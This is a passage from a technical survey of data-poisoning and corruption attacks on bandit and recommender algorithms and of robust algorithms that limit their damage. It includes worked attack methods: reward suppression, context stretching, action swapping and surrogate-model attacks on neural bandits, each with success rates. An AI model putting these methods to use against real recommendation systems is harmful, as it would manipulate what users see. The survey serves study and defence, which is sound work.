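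| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent makes a profit only if the learner chooses Right and the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom that often, Middle is better for the learner than Right.

Instead, the opponent can play Top for the first 500,000 rounds and Bottom for the next 500,000. Suppose the learner always chooses the column with the highest total so far, which a mean-based algorithm does approximately:

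| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner chooses | Opponent's total for these rounds | Learner's total for these rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 50,000 |
| 500,001–550,000 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50,000 |
| 550,001–1,000,000 | Bottom | Right | 900,000 | 0 |

In the last 450,000 rounds, the learner would earn 1 per round by playing Middle. But Middle's total fell by 500,000 in the first half, so it stays below Right's until the very end. The opponent collects 900,000 in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0.

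The learner has no regret. Its total is 0, the same as if it had always chosen Middle or Right, while always choosing Left would have brought −450,000. Policy regret does not reveal the problem either, because the opponent fixed its moves in advance and would have made the same ones against any learner.

The learner's loss does show up in its *swap regret*, which measures how much it would have gained by replacing one action with another in every round in which it chose that action. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained it 450,000. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret is sublinear, an opponent's total payoff can exceed the Stackelberg value times the number of rounds by at most a sublinear amount. The same limit applies to any learner with sublinear ordinary regret if it has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

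However, low swap regret would not stop Ma and Zhou's attacker, because the attack requires only low ordinary regret, which any algorithm with low swap regret also has.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the game's value is what the opponent can secure per round against any player. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that the opponent's total gain above this value cannot exceed the learner's regret. It also shows that, under certain conditions, an opponent who knows the learner's update rule can still gain order √T, even if random noise disturbs the payoffs the learner learns from.

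Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the opponent's best sequence of moves in games that are not zero-sum. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that even approximating this sequence is hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best. Their proof covers a broad class of deterministic mean-based learners that see the payoffs of all their actions, so it does not directly cover EXP3. It also uses games whose number of actions can grow with the horizon, and it does not protect a learner in a small game like the one above, where the opponent only needs to switch once from Top to Bottom.

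## LinUCB and EXP4 under the same attacks

Sites that tailor their choices to each visitor use contextual algorithms, and the attacks on UCB and EXP3 carry over to these with few changes. The attacker now has to make one arm look best for every kind of visitor instead of best on average, but contextual algorithms generalise from one visitor to the next, so false rewards for some visitors also affect the choices made for others. The attacker can also falsify the contexts.

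### How LinUCB chooses an arm

LinUCB represents each visitor as a list of d numerical features, the context x. Li and colleagues first present a version with a separate model for each arm. They assume that each arm has d unknown coefficients θ and that its expected reward is x·θ, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient.

LinUCB estimates the coefficients by *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty keeps the estimate stable while there is little data. For each arm, LinUCB keeps two running totals over the rounds in which it chose that arm:

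V = I + Σ x xᵀ and b = Σ r x

Here r is the observed reward and I is the identity matrix. The estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹b. For each new visitor, LinUCB chooses the arm with the highest value of

x·θ̂ + α √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

where α sets how wide the confidence interval is (about 2.36 for a 95% interval).

The coefficient vectors that are still plausible form an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions that past contexts have covered well and long in the others. The formula gives the highest reward that any vector in the ellipsoid predicts for this visitor. With a single feature that always equals 1, the bonus after N trials is α/√(N + 1), so LinUCB becomes a form of UCB. Li and colleagues derive the interval by assuming that an arm's rewards are independent once the contexts are known, which is false when an attacker sets the rewards.

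### False rewards from some readers change the estimate for all

Suppose a news site uses two features, a reader's interest in politics and in sport, and article A has the true coefficients (0.6, 0.4). The site has shown A to 10 readers who care only about politics, 10 who care only about sport and 20 with the context (0.8, 0.6), who like both. An attacker sets the rewards from these last 20 readers to zero and leaves the others alone. Without noise in the rewards, ridge regression gives these estimates:

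| Reader | Context | True expected reward | Estimate from genuine rewards | Estimate after the attack | √(xᵀV⁻¹x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics only | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Sport only | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Both | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The estimate for politics readers falls by almost two thirds, although every reward from those readers was genuine. Both groups' rewards are used to fit the same two coefficients, and the false zeros lower them.

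The last column is the same with or without the attack, because V contains only contexts. LinUCB's confidence interval is therefore as wide around the false estimate as it would be around the true one. After 40 readers the interval is still fairly wide, so LinUCB may keep showing A for a while, even though the upper bound for a politics reader drops from 1.12 to 0.75. But each time it shows A, the confidence ellipse shrinks around the wrong centre.

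### Making the other arms look worthless

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who sits between the user and the site and sees each context, choice and reward. Whenever the algorithm chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker replaces the reward with random noise that has a mean of zero. The attacker leaves rewards from the target unchanged.

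The attack assumes that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker knows without any estimation that zero is low enough. It also assumes that the target's expected reward is clearly positive in every context. The algorithm then faces an ordinary linear problem in which the target is best in every context, so an algorithm with sublinear regret again chooses the other arms in only o(T) rounds. LinUCB chooses them at most on the order of K(d log T)²/Δ² times, where Δ is the target's smallest lead over the other arms. The square of d reflects that LinUCB has to learn d coefficients for each arm before it stops choosing it.

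Garcelon and colleagues also test an adaptive attack that lowers rewards less. It extends Liu and Shroff's method to contextual bandits, using LinUCB's confidence ellipsoids, built from the clean rewards, to bound how far the chosen arm's expected reward may exceed the target's. The size of the reduction changes as the estimates improve, so the algorithm no longer faces a fixed problem and the general proof does not apply. This attack may also be easier to detect, for example by comparing each arm's recent average reward with older data. Noise around zero, by contrast, has a stable distribution and looks plausible in advertising, where most displays earn nothing.

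The attack on EXP4 also requires at least one expert to recommend the target in nearly every round. The attack makes that expert the best on the list, and because EXP4's regret guarantee is relative to the best expert, EXP4 then chooses the target in nearly every round too. Without such an expert, the attacker has limited influence because EXP4 averages its experts' recommendations. If no expert ever gives the target a probability above 20%, EXP4 cannot choose it more than 20% of the time on average. But a list that includes the policy of always showing one particular article meets this requirement for that article.

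Garcelon and colleagues tested LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and EXP4 on 40 randomly generated problems, running each algorithm for a million rounds on each problem. The synthetic problems had 10 arms, 30 features and 10 possible contexts. The others used ratings of 40 jokes from the Jester dataset and film ratings from MovieLens. Linear Thompson sampling draws coefficients for each arm, while ordinary Thompson sampling draws means. EXP4 had ten experts. Eight recommended random arms, one always recommended the target and one always recommended the best arm for the context. The table shows how often the algorithms chose the target without an attack, with zero-average noise and under the adaptive attack.

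| Algorithm | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 8.7% / 99.6% / 99.6% | 2.4% / 86.2% / 92.1% | 2.5% / 93.2% / 94.5% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 9.2% / 97.8% / 99.9% | 2.3% / 78.5% / 97.7% | 3.0% / 84.6% / 99.0% |
| ε-greedy | 11.1% / 99.98% / 99.98% | 2.2% / 99.96% / 99.98% | 0.3% / 99.9% / 99.98% |
| EXP4 | 9.4% / 99.4% / 99.3% | 2.9% / 98.8% / 98.9% | 1.8% / 93.4% / 93.6% |

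On synthetic data, all four algorithms chose the target in at least about 97.8% of rounds. EXP4 chose other arms about 6,300 times under the noise attack, which fits its regret bound of about 6,800 for ten arms and ten experts. EXP4 was no harder to steer than LinUCB, but the expert set suited the attacker.

The lower figures on Jester probably reflect slower learning rather than resistance to the attacks. With 40 jokes and 35 features, LinUCB has 1,400 coefficients to estimate, compared with 300 in the synthetic problems, so it spends more of the million rounds exploring. The attacked algorithms' clean regret grew in proportion to T because the target was not the best arm for every user.

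### Falsifying the context

An attacker may be able to change the information the algorithm receives about a visitor but not the visitor's behavior. The reward then still depends on the true context, but the algorithm associates it with a false one.

Garcelon and colleagues' attack on LinUCB only makes contexts longer. If LinUCB is about to choose an arm outside a set of target arms, the attacker multiplies every feature by the same number. LinUCB still chooses the same arm, since every arm's estimate and bonus grow by the same factor. But it then records an ordinary reward for an unusually long context, so it estimates small coefficients for that arm.

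Suppose some target arm always has an expected reward of at least 0.25. The attacker multiplies the context by 2/0.25 = 8. An arm that earns 0.8 then appears to earn 0.1, well below the target. That arm's bonus also shrinks eightfold, because a context eight times as long adds as much to V as 64 observations of the original.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that LinUCB then chooses the other arms only about (log T)³ times, provided that the stretched contexts stay within the permitted length. In the tests, some exceeded that length, and the attacker shortened them to the limit. The target set contained 30% of the arms, so even an unattacked algorithm chose from it fairly often. The table gives averages over 20 runs of a million rounds each, without and with the attack.

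| Algorithm | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% / 98.6% | 26.6% / 98.4% | 31.1% / 99.6% |
| ε-greedy | 25.7% / 89.7% | 25.9% / 99.9% | 31.8% / 99.9% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2% / 30.9% | 26.1% / 97.3% | 33.2% / 98.8% |

A cruder version of the attack works on a site that updates LinUCB in batches. If an attacker plants d false records for each non-target arm in the first batch, where d is the number of features, LinUCB will choose the target arm in every later round with high probability. With 10 arms and 30 features, that is 270 records. For a horizon of a million rounds, each record must contain a context vector thousands of times longer than a genuine one, so a simple range check would catch them.

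### How far randomness helps

Linear Thompson sampling resisted this attack on synthetic data, perhaps because the attacker has to predict the next choice. The attacker scales up the context when it expects a non-target arm, but the algorithm may draw a target arm instead. The algorithm then underestimates the target's coefficients, which undermines the attack. Garcelon and colleagues suspect this is what happened, but do not explain why the attack succeeded against the same algorithm on Jester and MovieLens. As with EXP3, randomness did not stop the attacks on rewards, which happen after the algorithm chooses.

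In another of their experiments, the attacker controls a single user's device, for instance through malware that edits cookies, and looks for the smallest change to that user's context that makes the algorithm choose the arm the user likes least. This worked on 88.3% of the user's visits against LinUCB on synthetic data and on 99.99% on MovieLens, but only on 18.2% and 5.6% against linear Thompson sampling. A simplification in the attack explains this difference better than Thompson sampling's random draws do. The exact calculation for attacking Thompson sampling was intractable, so the attacker used a simplified one. With a similar simplification, the attack on LinUCB succeeded on only 13.8% and 4.1% of visits.

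*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attack on neural contextual bandits, which predict rewards with a neural network instead of a linear formula. The attacker sees neither the rewards nor the network. It watches contexts and choices, trains its own model to imitate the victim, and uses this model to find small changes to the features that should lead the victim to a bad arm. It also runs a bandit algorithm to learn how to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection. The attacker altered the context in only 4% of 5,000 rounds, choosing rounds in which an attack looked likely to succeed, do damage and escape notice.

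On Yelp restaurant data, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time against NeuralUCB, which adds a confidence bonus to the network's prediction, and 66.0% of the time against NeuralTS, the randomised counterpart based on Thompson sampling. Randomness thus made the attack less reliable.

Two algorithms designed to resist manipulation did better. The attack's success rate was 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, which gives less weight to suspicious observations, and 58.2% against the algorithm in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021). Ding and colleagues prove that their algorithm has sublinear regret even if an attacker alters both rewards and contexts. An attack can still succeed often in selected rounds, because the guarantee limits total regret and not the outcome of each attempt.

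### Swapping the chosen arm

In an *action attack*, the site chooses one article but the attacker displays another, and the algorithm credits the reward to the article it chose. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) describes an attack that replaces each non-target choice with a random mix of the target and the worst arm, so that every other arm seems to earn slightly less than the target. The attack cannot work if the target is the worst arm, because the attacker has no lower reward to pass on. Otherwise, an attacker who knows the coefficients needs on the order of log² T swaps against LinUCB, and one who has to estimate them needs on the order of log³ T. In tests with ten arms and a million rounds, the estimating attacker made LinUCB choose the target in 88% to 92% of rounds.

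### When the arms share one parameter

All these attacks rely on each arm having its own coefficients, so false rewards for article A don't change the estimate for article B. In another common model, the arms have different features but share one coefficient vector θ. For example, the site might describe articles by topic and length, and learn how much readers value each. Lowering one article's reward then changes the predictions for all of them, including the target. Zeng and colleagues observe that attacks in this literature commonly suppress the other arms' rewards, but this strategy can fail when the arms share θ.

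Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give an example with three arms:

| Arm | Features | True reward with θ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second arm | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Third arm | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The first feature could represent an article's political leaning and the second its quality. The target would then be a neutral article of moderate quality, and its two rivals would be higher-quality articles that lean in opposite directions.

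If the attack succeeds, the algorithm chooses the target in almost every round, and the attacker can falsify only a few of its rewards. Most of the target's rewards are therefore genuine, and the algorithm learns that the target is worth 1. This fixes the second coefficient at 1, so the attacker can influence only the first, a. The second arm then appears to be worth 2 + a and the third 2 − a. These values add up to 4, so at least one of the two arms appears to be worth 2 or more, which is better than the target. For the neutral article to look best, readers would have to appear to dislike both political sides, which a linear model cannot represent because it treats disliking one side as liking the other.

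The attack is possible without the third arm, because with a = −2 the second arm seems to be worth 0 and the target still seems to be worth 1.

The general condition has the same form. Wang and colleagues look for a false coefficient vector θ̃ that

- gives the target its true expected reward,
- gives every other arm a reward lower by at least ε, and
- is no longer than the model allows.

An attack with sublinear cost is possible against every no-regret algorithm if and only if such a vector exists with ε > 0. Standard software can find the largest ε by solving a convex optimisation problem.

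If ε is positive, the attacker generates the other arms' rewards from θ̃, and the usual argument about low regret applies. Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, which is harder. When no such vector exists, ordinary LinUCB with a suitable ridge penalty resists every attack of sublinear cost, although it was not designed to withstand false rewards. In a bandit without contexts, the arms' mean rewards are unrelated, so a suitable θ̃ always exists. This is why the earlier attacks on UCB did not face this obstacle.

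The protection prevents the attacker from promoting one particular arm, but it does not limit the algorithm's regret. In the three-arm example, an attacker who cannot promote the first arm can still promote the third. The false vector (−1, 0) gives the third arm its true reward of 1, the first arm 0 and the second −1. LinUCB then settles on the third arm, which is worth 1, when the best arm is worth 3, so its clean regret is about 2 per round. This attack would be enough for a competitor who only wants to keep the second article off the page.

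An attacker who does not know θ can test the condition during the attack. Wang and colleagues' attacker first falsifies all rewards so that the target looks best. The algorithm then chooses the target often, which reveals its true reward to the attacker. The attacker then solves the optimisation problem and, if ε is positive, continues with the resulting θ̃. Against LinUCB, the total change to the rewards is of order T^(3/4), or about 31,600 over a million rounds if constants are ignored. Against Robust Phase Elimination, a linear algorithm built to tolerate some corruption, it is of order T^(4/5), or about 63,100. The observed rewards follow a different pattern after the first stage, so monitoring for sudden changes might detect the attack.

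*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to reinforcement learning problems with a similar linear structure, in which each action also affects the situation the algorithm faces next. For single-step problems, the test reduces to the one for bandits. The researchers also applied it to linear approximations of standard reinforcement learning environments. Attacks were markedly harder in environments the test classified as robust, but the theory does not guarantee this outside the linear approximation.

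## Corruption chosen before or after the algorithm picks its arm

EXP3 tolerates some kinds of false rewards very well, even though an attacker can steer it to almost any arm. The damage depends on when the attacker decides on each change. An attacker who must decide before EXP3 draws its arm wastes most of the effort on rewards that EXP3 never receives, while one who sees the arm first can change only the reward that EXP3 will receive.

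### Two ways of adding up false rewards

Write x(i, t) for the clean reward of arm i in round t, and y(i, t) for the reward that the algorithm observes if it chooses that arm. There are two natural totals for the changes:

C = Σₜ |y(aₜ, t) − x(aₜ, t)|

C∞ = Σₜ maxᵢ |y(i, t) − x(i, t)|

The attack cost C counts only changes to the arms that the algorithm chose. The *corruption level* C∞ counts the largest change to any arm in each round, chosen or not, so it is never smaller than C. Many papers call C "strong corruption" and C∞ "weak corruption".

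The two totals can be very different for the same attack. Suppose again that arms A and B have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and that an attacker sets A's reward to 0 in each of a million rounds. C∞ is then about 600,000, but C is about 65 against UCB1 and about 1,000 against EXP3, because both algorithms soon stop choosing A. Ma and Zhou's attack has the same structure, so C∞ is typically of order T, while C is of order √T in the easy case.

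### What pre-draw corruption can do to EXP3

In *pre-draw corruption*, the attacker fixes the changes to all arms before the algorithm draws one. The observed rewards are then just another adversarial sequence, and EXP3's regret bound holds for them. What remains is to get from observed regret to clean regret. For any fixed arm k, the clean shortfall in round t splits into three parts:

x(k, t) − x(aₜ, t) = [y(k, t) − y(aₜ, t)] + [x(k, t) − y(k, t)] + [y(aₜ, t) − x(aₜ, t)]

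Summed over all rounds, the first bracket is at most the observed regret R. The second is at most C∞, and the third is at most C. Therefore

clean regret ≤ R + C∞ + C ≤ R + 2C∞

For two arms and a million rounds, EXP3's regret bound is about 1,665, and 111 units of corruption chosen before the draw can raise it to at most 1,887. The inequality also holds for UCB1 but does not keep its regret low, because the same 111 units can raise UCB1's observed regret R, and with it the clean regret, to about 100,000.

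A pre-draw attacker therefore requires no new algorithm when the rewards are adversarial anyway. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, make this point and study only attackers who see the chosen arm. (With stochastic rewards there is more to gain, because an algorithm can try to keep its regret logarithmic.)

### Why the argument fails after the draw

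In *post-draw corruption*, the attacker sees which arm was drawn before deciding on the change. Suppose the attacker sets A's reward to 0 only in the rounds when EXP3 draws A. Nobody observes A's reward in the other rounds, so we can count it as either 0 or unchanged. If we count it as 0, EXP3's bound of 1,665 holds, but C∞ is about 600,000, which makes the inequality useless. If we count it as unchanged, C∞ is only about 1,000, but the observed rewards then depend on the draw, and EXP3's bound does not cover such rewards.

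The bound fails because of importance weighting. When EXP3 draws an arm that had probability p, changing the reward by 1 changes that arm's estimate by 1/p, which is 100 if p is 0.01.

A pre-draw attacker gains nothing on average from EXP3 dividing each observed reward by the arm's draw probability. Suppose the attacker lowers a rarely chosen arm's reward by 1 in each of 100 rounds, and EXP3 draws that arm about once. The arm's estimated total reward falls by about 100, and C∞ is also 100. A post-draw attacker can wait for that one draw and get the same effect with one unit of corruption. Di and Gu (2026) describe this strategy in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, where the attacker can leave most rounds uncorrupted and use the whole budget on draws of rarely chosen arms.

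At the learning rate recommended for a million rounds, one false loss on an arm that EXP3 picks with probability 0.001 adds 1,000 to the arm's estimated loss and more than halves its weight. If the arm is better than its competitor by 0.1 per round, EXP3 needs about 10,000 uncorrupted rounds to offset that error.

Other algorithms can avoid dividing by p, but none can completely remove the attacker's advantage. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. A post-draw attacker with a budget of 1,000 replaces the good arm's first 1,000 rewards with 0. Until the algorithm has chosen that arm more than 1,000 times, it sees only zeros and cannot tell the arms apart. If the good arm is equally likely to be any of the ten, the algorithm first chooses an average of 4.5 other arms more than 1,000 times each, so it loses at least 4,500 on average.

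An attacker who acts before the draw and has the same budget must erase the good arm's reward in every round, so the budget runs out after 1,000 rounds, during which the algorithm can lose at most 1,000. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker who acts after the draw can force regret of order KC on any algorithm with K arms, even one that is given the budget C.

### Timing and measure are the same distinction

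Some papers distinguish attackers by whether they act before or after the algorithm picks its arm, and others by how to add up the changes to the rewards. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two approaches are equivalent. An attacker who acts after the pick follows a rule such as "if the arm is A, subtract 0.6; if it is B, do nothing". The attacker could write this rule down before the pick, with a change specified for every arm. Only the change to the picked arm takes effect, so C is the fair measure of the attacker's effort. C∞ corresponds to an attacker who has to commit to an amount before the pick, whichever arm is picked.

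This helps decide which total applies in practice. A bot that visits a news site must make the visit before it knows which article will appear, and it can change the click by at most 1. C∞ therefore applies, even though the bot sees the article before it decides whether to click. If 1,000 fake visits replace genuine ones, C∞ is at most 1,000, and EXP3's bound rises by at most 2,000 clicks. An intruder who edits the click log can choose which rounds to change after seeing what the site showed. The site can then lose almost 100,000 clicks from changes totalling about 1,000, as in the attack on arms A and B.

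Liu and colleagues' main results are for linear bandits in which all arms share one coefficient vector θ, with one coefficient for each of d features. With θ fixed and logarithmic factors left out, the best possible regret is of order

d√T + √d·C∞ for pre-draw corruption

d√T + d·C for post-draw corruption

With 100 features, a unit of corruption therefore adds about 10 to the regret if the attacker commits before the draw and about 100 if the attacker commits afterwards. He, Zhou and colleagues had already obtained the d·C rate in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) by giving less weight to uncertain observations. Since C never exceeds C∞, their result also implied a rate of d·C∞. Liu and colleagues closed the gap between d·C∞ and √d·C∞.

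Their algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase it draws arms from a fixed distribution, estimates θ by regression and then drops the arms that are clearly behind. Let G be the average of a aᵀ over the arms a in this distribution. It is possible to choose the distribution so that aᵀG⁻¹a is at most d for every remaining arm. In a phase of m rounds, changing the reward of the drawn arm a by c moves the estimate for another arm b by

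c × bᵀG⁻¹a / m

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, bᵀG⁻¹a is at most √(bᵀG⁻¹b) × √(aᵀG⁻¹a), which is at most √d × √d = d. A post-draw attacker can pick the rounds in which bᵀG⁻¹a is this large. A pre-draw attacker is limited by its average size over the random draw, which is at most √d because the average of its square is bᵀG⁻¹b.

This calculation requires random draws. If an algorithm is deterministic, the attacker can compute the next arm and change only that arm's reward. C∞ then equals C, so the lower bound of d·C becomes a lower bound of d·C∞. Liu and colleagues conclude that no deterministic algorithm can benefit from the weaker measure. Some earlier algorithms also worked by elimination but fixed only how often to play each arm in a phase, which allowed a deterministic schedule. Liu and colleagues draw the arms at random in every round, and this small change makes the better rate possible.

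Deterministic algorithms do better when the errors are spread evenly over time. Liu and colleagues show that one such algorithm has a corruption term of √d × √(T Σₜ cₜ²), where cₜ is the change to the chosen arm's reward in round t. If every reward is off by the same amount, this term equals √d·C. But if an attacker changes 111 rewards by 1 each over a million rounds, C is 111 while √(T Σₜ cₜ²) is about 10,500. The result is therefore more useful for a slightly wrong model than for a deliberate attack.

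### ExpRb and its compensation for rare arms

Yang and colleagues consider a sender who chooses routes for data packets while an attacker watches the traffic. When the attacker sees packets on a path, they flood it with dummy packets to slow it down. This is a real example of post-draw corruption, because the attacker can leave the other paths alone. The sender actually experiences the delays, so Yang and colleagues calculate its regret from the altered rewards. This regret differs from regret based on the clean rewards by at most the attacker's budget.

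Their algorithm, ExpRb, is EXP3 with an addition to the observed reward. It has a robustness parameter Φ, which must be at least as large as the attacker's budget. For each arm, it also keeps a record q, which starts at 1 and roughly tracks the lowest probability at which it has drawn the arm. If it draws an arm with a probability p below q, it adds

b = min(Φ(1 − p/q), 1)

to the reward before dividing by p, and then lowers q to p. (If the cap of 1 applies, it lowers q by only a fraction 1/Φ.) If p is not below q, it adds nothing.

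For example, suppose Φ is 100 and an arm's probability has fallen from a record of 0.5 to 0.499. ExpRb then adds 0.2 to the observed reward, which raises the arm's estimate by about 0.4. Leaving the cap aside, each addition raises the estimate by exactly Φ(1/p − 1/q). The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving a total of Φ(1/q − 1) for the current q. An attacker with a budget of Φ can have lowered the estimate by at most Φ/q, since no unit of corruption counted for more than 1/q. The additions therefore make up for all but at most Φ of the damage, however small q has become.

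ExpRb cannot tell whether anyone has altered a reward, so it adds this compensation in any case. The total is limited because ExpRb chooses uniformly in a fraction γ of the rounds, which keeps every probability at γ/K or above. Since 1 − p/q is at most ln(q/p), the additions for one arm total at most Φ ln(K/γ), and those for all arms at most KΦ ln(K/γ). With Φ equal to the attacker's budget, Yang and colleagues obtain a regret of order

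√(KT log K) + KΦ log T

Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the lower bound of order KC.

For two arms, a million rounds and γ = √(K ln K / T), the compensation is at most about 15 per unit of budget. Protection against 111 units therefore adds at most about 1,650 to the regret bound, which is almost as much as EXP3's whole bound, and protection against 1,000 units adds at most about 14,900.

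### Adversarial rewards and shared features

ExpRb treats every arm separately, so its regret bound grows with the number of arms, K. If a site has 1,000 articles but describes them with 20 features, a bound that grows with the number of features, d, would be far lower. When rewards are linear in the features and the coefficients θ may change arbitrarily from round to round, the problem is an adversarial linear bandit. Post-draw corruption is still a separate problem, because the attacker's changes can depend on the drawn arm and need not be linear in the features, so they can't be treated as changes in θ. Regret is also measured on the clean rewards, not the altered ones.

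Liu and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √(d³T) + dC for this problem. They kept the weights on the observations small by drawing from a more concentrated distribution, but this made the first term √d times larger than it would be without corruption. They left open whether d√T + dC is possible.

Di and Gu prove that it is. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, is a form of *follow-the-regularized-leader* (FTRL). Algorithms of this type choose the arm probabilities that minimise estimated past loss plus a penalty that keeps the probabilities spread out. EXP3 is the case in which the penalty is the negative entropy of the probabilities. CRW-FTRL gives each arm i a number rᵢ, called its radius, which is at least 1 and never decreases. The radii enter the algorithm in three places:

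1. The reward estimates are scaled so that a change of c in the observed reward moves arm i's estimate by at most 3|c|rᵢ, whichever arm CRW-FTRL drew. Over the whole game, an attacker with budget C can therefore lower arm i's estimate by at most 3C times its final radius.
2. The penalty contains a bonus for each arm in proportion to its radius. The bonus is large enough to cancel this damage and the random error in the estimates.
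3. In each round, CRW-FTRL chooses the radii and the arm probabilities together, and raises the radii only as far as the first step requires. An increase in an arm's radius costs regret only in proportion to the arm's current probability. The increases therefore add only about dC log(dT) to the regret on account of the attacker.

If the arms share no features, the condition on the radii makes rᵢ roughly the largest value 1/p has reached for arm i. ExpRb's 1/q tracks the same quantity, so CRW-FTRL can be seen as extending ExpRb's idea to arms that share features. Di and Gu credit the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 with proposing the core algorithm and the main proof strategy.

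With high probability, the regret for K arms is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds even if an adaptive adversary sets the clean rewards and the attacker sees both the arm and its clean reward. The algorithm can replace a continuous set of arms with a fine grid. For this grid, log K is about d log T, so the bound becomes d√T + dC.

This settles how regret grows, but not which algorithm to use in practice. For 20 features, 1,000 arms, a million rounds and a failure probability of 1%, Di and Gu's explicit bound is about 2.75 million even with no attacker. Rewards in their model lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2 million, and the bound becomes informative only over longer horizons. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with d, so finding an efficient algorithm for general sets of arms remains an open problem. Even with a short list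 of arms, each round requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, and Di and Gu have no solver for it with a proven running time.

The table lists the best rates for each setting, with logarithmic factors left out.

| Setting | Pre-draw corruption | Post-draw corruption, budget known |
|---|---|---|
| K separate arms, adversarial rewards | √(KT) + C∞ (EXP3.P) | √(KT) + KC (ExpRb) |
| Linear, fixed θ | d√T + √d·C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | d√T + dC (He and colleagues) |
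| Linear, changing θ | d√T + √d·C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | d√T + dC (Di and Gu) |

### Protection only up to a budget

Ma and Zhou's attack controls every algorithm with sublinear regret, including ExpRb and CRW-FTRL. The guarantees of these two algorithms are still correct, because they cover only attackers who stay within the corruption budget for which the algorithm was set. Within that budget, the bound on clean regret also limits how often an attacker can make the algorithm choose the target arm. If the target is worse than the best arm by 0.1 per round and clean regret is at most 20,000, the algorithm chooses the target at most 200,000 times in a million rounds. An attacker who wants the target chosen in almost every round therefore has to exceed the budget.

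With a higher budget, an attacker needs more corruption to control the algorithm, but regret is also higher when nobody attacks. He et al. show that in linear bandits, corruption of order R/d instead of R is enough to force linear regret on an algorithm whose regret without corruption is at most R. Their algorithm comes close to this limit. With a budget of C̄, its regret is of order d√T + dC̄ as long as C is at most C̄, and can be linear when C is larger.

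Protection up to a budget of √T therefore leaves the order of the regret bound unchanged, since dC̄ is then at most d√T. With 20 features, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, both terms are 20,000 if constants and logarithms are left out. Raising the budget to 10,000 increases dC̄ to 200,000, and the algorithm may incur that regret even if every reward is genuine.

This also answers part of a question that Yang and colleagues left open, whether an algorithm must know the attacker's budget to keep its regret sublinear. An operator who knows nothing about the attacker can set the budget the algorithm assumes to √T. Liu and colleagues point out that regret is then of order √T + C², ignoring the number of features. If C is below √T, the guarantee applies, and if C is larger, C² exceeds T and the bound is trivially true. Wang and colleagues' limit implies that no algorithm can improve C² to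 C without knowing C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) adds that settling for a high-probability guarantee doesn't help. With a failure probability of 1/T², such a guarantee would imply nearly the same bound on average regret, which the limit rules out.

Not knowing the budget matters much less for pre-draw corruption. EXP3 doesn't require the budget as an input, and a method by Wei, Dann and Zimmert can convert many algorithms that require C∞ into ones that don't, with an extra logarithmic factor in the regret bound. The method runs several copies of an algorithm with different budgets and randomly draws which copy to follow. It works only if the attacker fixes the corruption before that draw.

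A very large budget can make ExpRb's protection worthless. With arms A and B, a budget of 10,000 allows up to about 149,000 in compensation over a million rounds, more than the 100,000 in reward lost by always choosing the worse arm.

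## Stochastic bandits with a limited amount of corruption

If the clean rewards come from fixed distributions, an algorithm can aim for more than EXP3's regret of order √T. It can try to keep logarithmic regret when nobody attacks and to lose only about as much as the attacker puts in when somebody does. Lykouris and colleagues introduced a model for this goal, in which each round has four steps:

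1. The algorithm settles on a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm draws a reward between 0 and 1 from its own fixed distribution.
3. The adversary, who knows these probabilities, these rewards and everything that happened earlier, changes any of the rewards.
4. The algorithm draws its arm and observes that arm's reward, changed or not.

The changes may total at most C∞ on any run. The adversary acts before the draw (pre-draw corruption), and most of the algorithms below depend on this timing.

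### Wider confidence intervals

Plain arm elimination can drop the best arm for good after a few hundred false rewards. The repair described earlier prevents this by adding C∞/n to the half-width of each confidence interval after n trials:

half-width = √(ln(2KT/δ)/n) + C∞/n

The drawback is that the test takes longer. The table shows how much longer for arms A and B, with means of 0.6 and 0.5, over a million rounds with a failure probability δ of 1%. All rewards are genuine, and the figures exclude noise.

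| Corruption allowed for | Trials of each arm before the algorithm drops B | Regret |
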